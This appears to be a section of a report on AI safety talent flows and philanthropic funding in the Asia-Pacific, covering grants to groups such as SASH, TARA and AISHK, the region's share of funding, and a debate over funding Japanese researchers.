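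A researcher's move to London or Berkeley can clearly benefit the field. Researchers there work alongside experienced colleagues and may get to test models that no state institute in Asia has received. Kyriacos himself cites Jan Leike of Anthropic and Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, as evidence of Australia's talent, although both made their reputations at companies based elsewhere.

Emigrants can also help the places they left. Kidd earned his doctorate in Queensland before helping to run MATS, and he used his knowledge of Australian researchers to decide that TARA deserved the money. He probably could not have done as much for Australian training if he had stayed in Brisbane. Such help depends on a few people staying interested in home, and it is more likely to be money and advice than daily supervision.

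When a graduate moves abroad, how much the region loses depends on what she would have done had she stayed. If she would otherwise have worked on advertising software in Manila, the Philippines loses little safety research when she joins a team in London. Singapore loses more if she leaves a funded safety post there that stays vacant for a year. The first case is probably more common now, because most cities in the region have few such posts. It will become less common if the new state institutes start hiring on the scale they have announced.

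TARA recruits people who can't easily move, so its students should be more likely than MATS fellows to stay in the region. But the programmes TARA wants to send them to next include MATS and LASR, which are full-time and mostly overseas. A parent who could not spend five weeks in London before TARA will face the same obstacle after it. Remote part-time research programmes such as SPAR, which some of the first cohort joined, suit these graduates better. SASH's fellowship is closer to home for many of them, but it still requires eleven weeks in Singapore.

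TARA could learn much more from its next follow-up by asking graduates which country they work in, whether they had a job offer before the course began, and whether they now supervise anyone.

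## Who pays, and whether money is the main shortage

Universities and state institutes employ some of the graduates who want to do safety research close to home, but most nonprofit groups in the region rely on volunteers or on a few private donors in the United States and Europe.

### How foreign money reaches a local group

The simplest route is a direct grant from a large foundation. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Coefficient Giving finds most of its recipients through its own research. It also has an open call that covers training programmes, local groups and co-working spaces, and it decides on applications within three months.

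The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) instead advises rich individuals on their giving. In 2025 its only donor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve evaluators estimated how much good each applicant would do with each additional dollar, and Tallinn decided how much weight to give each evaluator. Software turned these judgements into proposed grants, which Tallinn could adjust.

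SFF lists a 2025 award of US$336,000 to SASH, including a US$36,000 matching pledge that Tallinn pays only if other donors also give. Applicants who accepted part of their money in this form got a better score, because each dollar from Tallinn would bring in money from elsewhere.

Regranting is meant for smaller, faster grants. A donor gives a budget to a regrantor, someone who knows the field and can fund projects without asking a committee. Manifund, an American platform for such grants, says it can sometimes get money into a recipient's bank account in under a week.

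For example, Kyriacos asked for US$14,901 in 2024 for TARA's pilot, including US$3,380 for rooms in case no university offered free ones. Ryan Kidd paid the whole amount, explaining that the course cost little per participant and that he probably knew Australian talent better than other funders did. He also disclosed that he was an Australian citizen and an unpaid adviser to the organisation running the course. A committee in San Francisco would have had fewer personal ties but known less about engineers in Melbourne. Groups that no regrantor knows can't benefit from such knowledge.

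Small groups often also need a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives a grant on behalf of a group without its own legal or charitable status. The sponsor signs the agreement, keeps the accounts and usually takes a percentage of the grant. SASH had no company of its own for most of 2025, so Impact Academy Limited received its SFF grant. Luminate's *DotAsia Foundation* records US$110,000 for AI Safety Asia (AISA) that went through the foundation.

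A sponsor can also make a grant easier for the donor. *Request for Proposals*, a call for work on AI governance, accepts applications from anywhere but warns that charities outside the United States may need extra checks. By 2026, within about a year of needing a sponsor itself, SASH had its own company and was acting as a sponsor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund names that company as the recipient of Neo Research's grant.

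### The main funders

Manifund compiled these figures on 1 November 2026, and many are estimates:

| Funder | Given in 2025 (US$) | Expected in 2026 (US$) | Open to applications in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 million | 1 billion | Through specific calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | 250 million | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 million | 200 million | No open call |
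| Macroscopic | 30 million | 100 million | Answers few proposals |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 million | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 million | 64 million | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | None | 45 million | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | About 15 million | 40 million | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 million | 20 million | No open call |
| BlueDot Impact | Almost none | 11 million | Yes |
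| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | About 10 million | Yes |
| Manifund | 6 million | 8 million | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 million | 4 million | Yes |

The totals are about US$566 million for 2025 and US$1.85 billion for 2026. They include some double counting because funders give to one another's programmes. Coefficient's billion also covers catastrophic risks other than AI. Even so, the field has far more money than a year earlier.

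Much of this money is hard to apply for without already knowing the funders. Six of the funders, which together expect to give about US$710 million in 2026, were taking few or no applications in November. They mostly find recipients themselves, which favours people who already meet grant-makers at conferences in San Francisco or London. AI Safety Hong Kong (AISHK) included travel to such conferences in the most expensive version of its funding request.

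Small requests also justify little staff time. Coefficient has about 75 people working on AI safety grants, so each has to give out about US$13 million a year, or roughly US$58,000 per working day. At that rate, a US$20,000 grant to a reading group in Hong Kong would justify about a third of a day's work, which is too little to learn much about Hong Kong.

*We're building grantmaking.ai*, the announcement of a site for small grants, argues that the field lacks the staff and systems to give away its new billions well. The site's first round suggests that money was short too. It had US$1 million for 581 applications, and reviewers endorsed 91, but only 33 received money. If all 33 were among those endorsed, 58 endorsed projects went unfunded. Funding them at the same average grant would have taken about US$1.8 million more. AISHK had applied through the site before turning to Manifund, where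 it reported having raised nothing.

One important source of small grants has also shrunk. The Long-Term Future Fund used to make 100 to 200 grants a year, but it made only 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, had published no grants by November. Tan (2024) reports that one Long-Term Future Fund grant, for US$61,460, helped keep WhiteBox Research in Manila going until about August 2024.

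BlueDot has partly filled the gap. By November it had made 95 grants to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity, averaging about US$59,500, and 1,181 smaller ones averaging about US$3,000. Its totals don't show how many recipients live in Asia.

### The region's share

SFF offers the easiest way to estimate the Asia-Pacific share because it publishes the recipient of each recommendation. In 2025 SASH was the only recipient clearly based in the region, with 1.0% of the US$34.33 million total. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classifies 86% of the total as AI funding, and SASH's share of that was about 1.1%.

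In 2026 SFF recommended US$970,000 for SASH, US$667,000 for Neo Research and US$532,000 for Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian group. These grants make up 3.4% of the round's US$63.13 million. Their total is more than six times the region's 2025 amount, but three-quarters of it, the grants for SASH and Neo Research, goes to one company in Singapore. Neither year's list includes a recognisably Japanese or Philippine group.

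The estimate has several gaps:

- SFF accounts for only about 6% of the 2025 total in Manifund's table. Coefficient may give Asia a larger or smaller share.
- Astralis, a British and Swedish foundation, makes AI safety capacity in Asia one of its priorities, but its website publishes no totals.
- Counting by location leaves out work on Asia done elsewhere. The Oxford China Policy Lab got US$1.6 million in SFF's 2026 round, more than SASH did.
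- FAR.AI appears as an American organisation, although it now has staff in Singapore.
- US$610,000 of the region's 2026 money consists of matching pledges, which may never be paid in full.

Astralis could increase the region's share considerably. It hopes to mobilise US$100 million in 2026, but even if half of that went to Asia, it would be less than 3% of the total in Manifund's table. The region's share of philanthropic AI safety funding is therefore probably a few per cent.

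### Grants on the public record

Other public records show a few grants besides SFF's. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two one-year grants for the dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports a much larger sum, but that money covers all of FAR.AI's work worldwide.

| Recipient | Date | Amount (US$) | Source of the money |
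|---|---|---|---|
| WhiteBox Research | 2023 | 12,000 | Renan Araujo, a regrantor on Manifund |
| WhiteBox Research | November 2023 | 61,460 | Long-Term Future Fund |
| TARA | Late 2024 | 14,901 | Ryan Kidd, a regrantor on Manifund |
| SASH | 2025 | 300,000, plus a match of up to 36,000 | SFF, through Impact Academy |
| AISA | 2025 | 110,000 | Luminate, through the DotAsia Foundation |
| Safe AI Forum | 2025 | 300,000 | Packard Foundation |
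| FAR.AI | 2025 | Over 30 million, for all its work | Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and others |
| AISA | Early 2026 | 100,000 | AISTOF, on Manifund |
| Safe AI Forum | 2026 | 150,000 | Packard Foundation |
| SASH | 2026 | 474,000, plus a match of up to 496,000 | SFF |
| Neo Research | 2026 | 553,000, plus a match of up to 114,000 | SFF, through SASH |
| Good Ancestors Policy | 2026 | 532,000 | SFF |
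| AISHK | 2026 | 20,000 to 85,000 requested | Nothing raised when it applied |

FAR.AI mentions Asia in its announcement only as one of the regions its workshops would reach. If it spent 5% of the US$30 million in Singapore, that would be US$1.5 million, more than SASH's SFF award for 2026.

The funding in the table doesn't explain how SASH grew to ten staff by autumn 2026. Even at US$100,000 each, ten people would cost about three times its 2025 SFF award, excluding fellows' stipends. Astralis may well have paid for much of the growth. It names SASH as a grantee without giving the amount, but its grants averaged about US$2 million in its first 18 months.

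Smaller groups don't always get all the money they request. WhiteBox Research sought US$136,240 to continue its fellowship, but Tan later reported US$93,200 for the second cohort. The Packard Foundation's grant for the scientists' dialogues halved between 2025 and 2026.

### Why public budgets seldom reach nonprofits

Japan's AI safety institute makes no research grants. Other public money goes through NEDO, a state agency that commissions industrial research, and GENIAC, a programme that subsidises computing power. Koskinen says both are designed for companies and consortia.

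To take on a contract, a group usually needs a legal entity, proper accounts and enough cash to cover its costs until it is paid. Few volunteer groups have all of these. Independent researchers are also unable to join the institute on secondment, because secondment requires an employer.

Changing these rules would take many meetings with officials, who are overloaded. Koskinen knows people who would do this work for pay but nobody who wants to volunteer, so the groups need private money before they can seriously try to get public money.

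Singapore also directs its research money to established institutions. AI Singapore's *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* describes a programme for Singapore-based universities and research institutes. A nonprofit such as SASH would probably have to join somebody else's project, as with the centres under the S$1 billion plan.

Governments have understandable reasons to fund research through universities. A ministry has to account for its spending, and a university already has auditors, a finance office and rules on research ethics. But a good researcher outside a university has to find a professor willing to act as a host.

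Britain's Alignment Project is more open, with over £27 million from government, companies and philanthropists. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and chose 60 projects. Other new programmes restrict where applicants can be based. AI Forge, which supports American government-funded research on controlling and understanding AI, accepts only universities in the United States. A safety fund set up by the company Mercor requires applicants to be in the United States or Britain.

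### How donors affect the choice of topic

Coefficient gave about 72% of the 2025 total in Manifund's table. Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient's money, also supports some of the smaller funders. He contributed US$29 million to SFF's 2026 round and gives to Lightcone Commons. A group that Moskovitz's advisers dislike may therefore have fewer alternative funders than it appears to.

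SASH's and Neo Research's SFF awards came from Tallinn alone. His priorities include certifying data centres, building off-switches and controlling AI through hardware. In the year of its first SFF award, SASH began the technical research that produced its verification device. The timing is consistent with donors influencing the choice of topic but doesn't prove it, because SASH's founder came from an AI governance group and the Singapore Consensus had already listed verification as a priority. Donors can also influence topics without requesting them, since applicants can read the list of priorities and propose something that matches.

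Other topics are harder to fund this way. Coefficient's programme for new organisations automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, which would rule out the Philippine workshops on call-centre work. Applicants proposing tests of everyday safety in Khmer or Tamil might also struggle to get funding unless they could connect the tests to severe misuse.

Donors outside the AI safety community have other interests. Luminate's grant to AISA came under "information ecosystems", and the Packard Foundation's 2026 grant for the scientists' dialogues came under democracy, rights and governance. Such donors give local groups more funding options, but also a reason to describe the same work differently to each donor.

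Short grants also affect which topics groups choose. AISA's US$100,000 from AISTOF paid for its crisis session and related events, all of which could be finished within months. A three-year study of whether officials handled the next AI crisis better would be more informative, but a group with only one year of funding can't responsibly hire someone for three years.

Foreign donors' preferences can still be useful. AISHK says the little discussion of AI risks in Hong Kong is mostly about bias, privacy and transparency. If no local donor or ministry will pay for work on loss of control, foreign donors may be its only source of funding.

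The more serious problem is a donor with a financial interest in the results. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a laboratory that took the foundation's money and tested OpenAI's models would have a conflict of interest. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, which makes it a safer source of funding for a group like Neo Research.

### The case for funding Japan

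In August 2026, Koskinen made the most detailed case for more money, after spending about 120 hours studying the finances and grant applications of Japanese groups and independent researchers. Koskinen estimated a funding gap of about US$2.1 million, excluding the state institute, and thought the groups could hire about 35 researchers and 10 other staff in 2027.

Koskinen puts the cost of employing one person at US$60,000 a year, so a donor who wants 45 full-time people should expect to pay at least US$2.7 million. The US$2.1 million would pay for only 35 people, or for all 45 for a little over nine months. Perhaps some would start later in the year or work part-time, or the groups expect other income. The plan is meant to work with anything from US$1.5 million to US$3.2 million, so the shortfall wouldn't stop it from going ahead.

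The comparison with the United States is also rough. For Japan, Koskinen takes an average salary for a mid-career researcher, ¥6.5 million or about US$40,000, and adds 50% for taxes, insurance and other costs, which gives about US$60,000. For the United States, Koskinen adds 30% to advertised salaries of US$80,000 to 110,000, which gives about US$105,000 to 140,000. On these figures, an American researcher costs about twice as much.

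But the American salaries are for entry-level jobs, while the Japanese one is a mid-career average. Comparing people with equal experience might make Japan look even cheaper. However, a researcher who could get a job at an AI company may not accept the average Japanese research salary. Employment costs add more to a salary in Japan, so the saving disappears once the Japanese salary reaches roughly US$70,000 to 95,000, depending on which American job it is compared with.

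The cost comparison also depends on the exchange rate. Koskinen's conversion implies about 160 yen to the dollar. At 120 yen, the same Japanese researcher would cost about US$81,000, and an American researcher would cost only 1.3 to 1.7 times as much.

Japan would probably still be cheaper than the United States, and cheaper than Singapore for some posts. SASH offered its head of operations at least US$125,000, not counting employer costs. Value for money also depends on what the researchers produce. Thirty-five new people would need experienced supervisors, and Tokyo may not have them.

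People close to Koskinen submitted 20 to 25 grant applications in 2026, and only tiny ones for venue fees succeeded. This is weak evidence that funders treat Japan worse than other places, because they reject most applications from everywhere. If each application had the same 5.7% chance as one in the grantmaking.ai round, there would be a 23% to 31% chance that all of them would fail. The failures are better evidence that good researchers can't rely on grants for a living, especially since most grants that were awarded lasted only 6 to 12 months.

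The loss of the Tokyo conference can also be explained in more than one way. Japanese groups had run the annual international conference since 2023, and in 2026 Noeon Research, a company involved in it, moved it to Oxford. Koskinen sees the move as proof that the event was good and that Tokyo lacked the funded groups to keep it. But Oxford has many AI governance researchers and is close to London, so the organisers might have wanted to go there anyway. The departure of people who had completed programmes such as MATS or ARENA is stronger evidence of a shortage of money, because they wanted to stay and do the work.

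Koskinen proposes a Japanese nonprofit that would raise money abroad, regrant it locally, and build a reserve so that it could promise people pay for more than a year. Volunteers have started the paperwork. The nonprofit could solve the problem of distant funders knowing little about Tokyo, and a foundation could make it one large grant instead of checking ten small groups.

It would also give a lot of power to people who know one another well. Koskinen runs one of the groups that would benefit, and the community is so small that almost any local grant-maker would have friends among the applicants. At a minimum, grant-makers should stay out of decisions about their own organisations, and someone from outside Japan should have a vote. The claim that US$2.1 million could increase Japan's impact at least tenfold has no comparable calculation behind it, and a donor can ignore it without rejecting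 the rest of the case.

### Does strategy have to come first?

Ajay, the Tokyo research engineer whose employer works for Japan's institute, replied that the argument about money is only "partially true". He thinks more money helps a country that already has a clear field strategy but changes nothing for one that doesn't. Such a strategy means a niche in AI safety that suits the country's needs and that it backs with research and a presence abroad. He asks what Japan is uniquely suited to work on and why a talented engineer would leave a good job to do it there.

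Ajay gives Singapore as his main example, because it chose verification and independent testing and then attracted FAR.AI. The order of events doesn't support him very well. Singapore AISI dates the S$50 million grant for its research centre to October 2022, two and a half years before the first Singapore Consensus. SASH also received its first SFF award in the same year it moved into technical research, rather than after years of success with a strategy. Ajay could fairly reply that the 2022 grant was for "trust technologies" and so already reflected a strategy, but then the government chose a subject and funded it at the same time. He also leaves open whether the strategy caused FAR.AI's arrival.

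The Philippine example supports him in one respect. SAIPH, a small group with a clear interest in AI governance, got a hearing in Congress, and for that it needed finished proposals more than a large budget. But the law it wants to shape has not passed, and neither SAIPH nor AI4PH appears in SFF's lists for 2025 or 2026. If a good strategy were enough to attract money, some should have arrived by now. Speaking to legislators also costs much less than running a laboratory, so the example is weak evidence of what researchers in Tokyo could do unpaid.

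Ajay's criticism is still useful to a donor because Koskinen says much more about how many people Japan could hire than about which problems they would solve. Thirty-five researchers on unrelated projects would have trouble supervising one another, while ten working on the same problem could share tools and check each other's results. But working out a good strategy takes skilled people months of reading, meetings and trial projects, and volunteers with full-time jobs have little time for that.

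Whether money is the main shortage also depends on the organisation. Japan's institute has a large budget but struggles to hire. AISHK's leaders plan to stay unpaid for about a year even if they get their grant. The grant would pay for rooms, events and translation, which can bring in newcomers but won't soon produce researchers. SASH can evidently afford to double its staff but struggles to find enough experienced people.

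Tokyo's nonprofits are the clearest case of a shortage of money, because they have trained people who want to stay but can't pay them salaries. A donor could test this by funding seven researchers at US$60,000 a year for three years. That would cost US$1.26 million, less than a single year of Koskinen's plan. If the researchers chose one problem to work on together, both Koskinen and Ajay should expect good results. If they worked on seven different problems and still produced good research and stayed in Japan, Ajay's case for putting strategy first would look much weaker.
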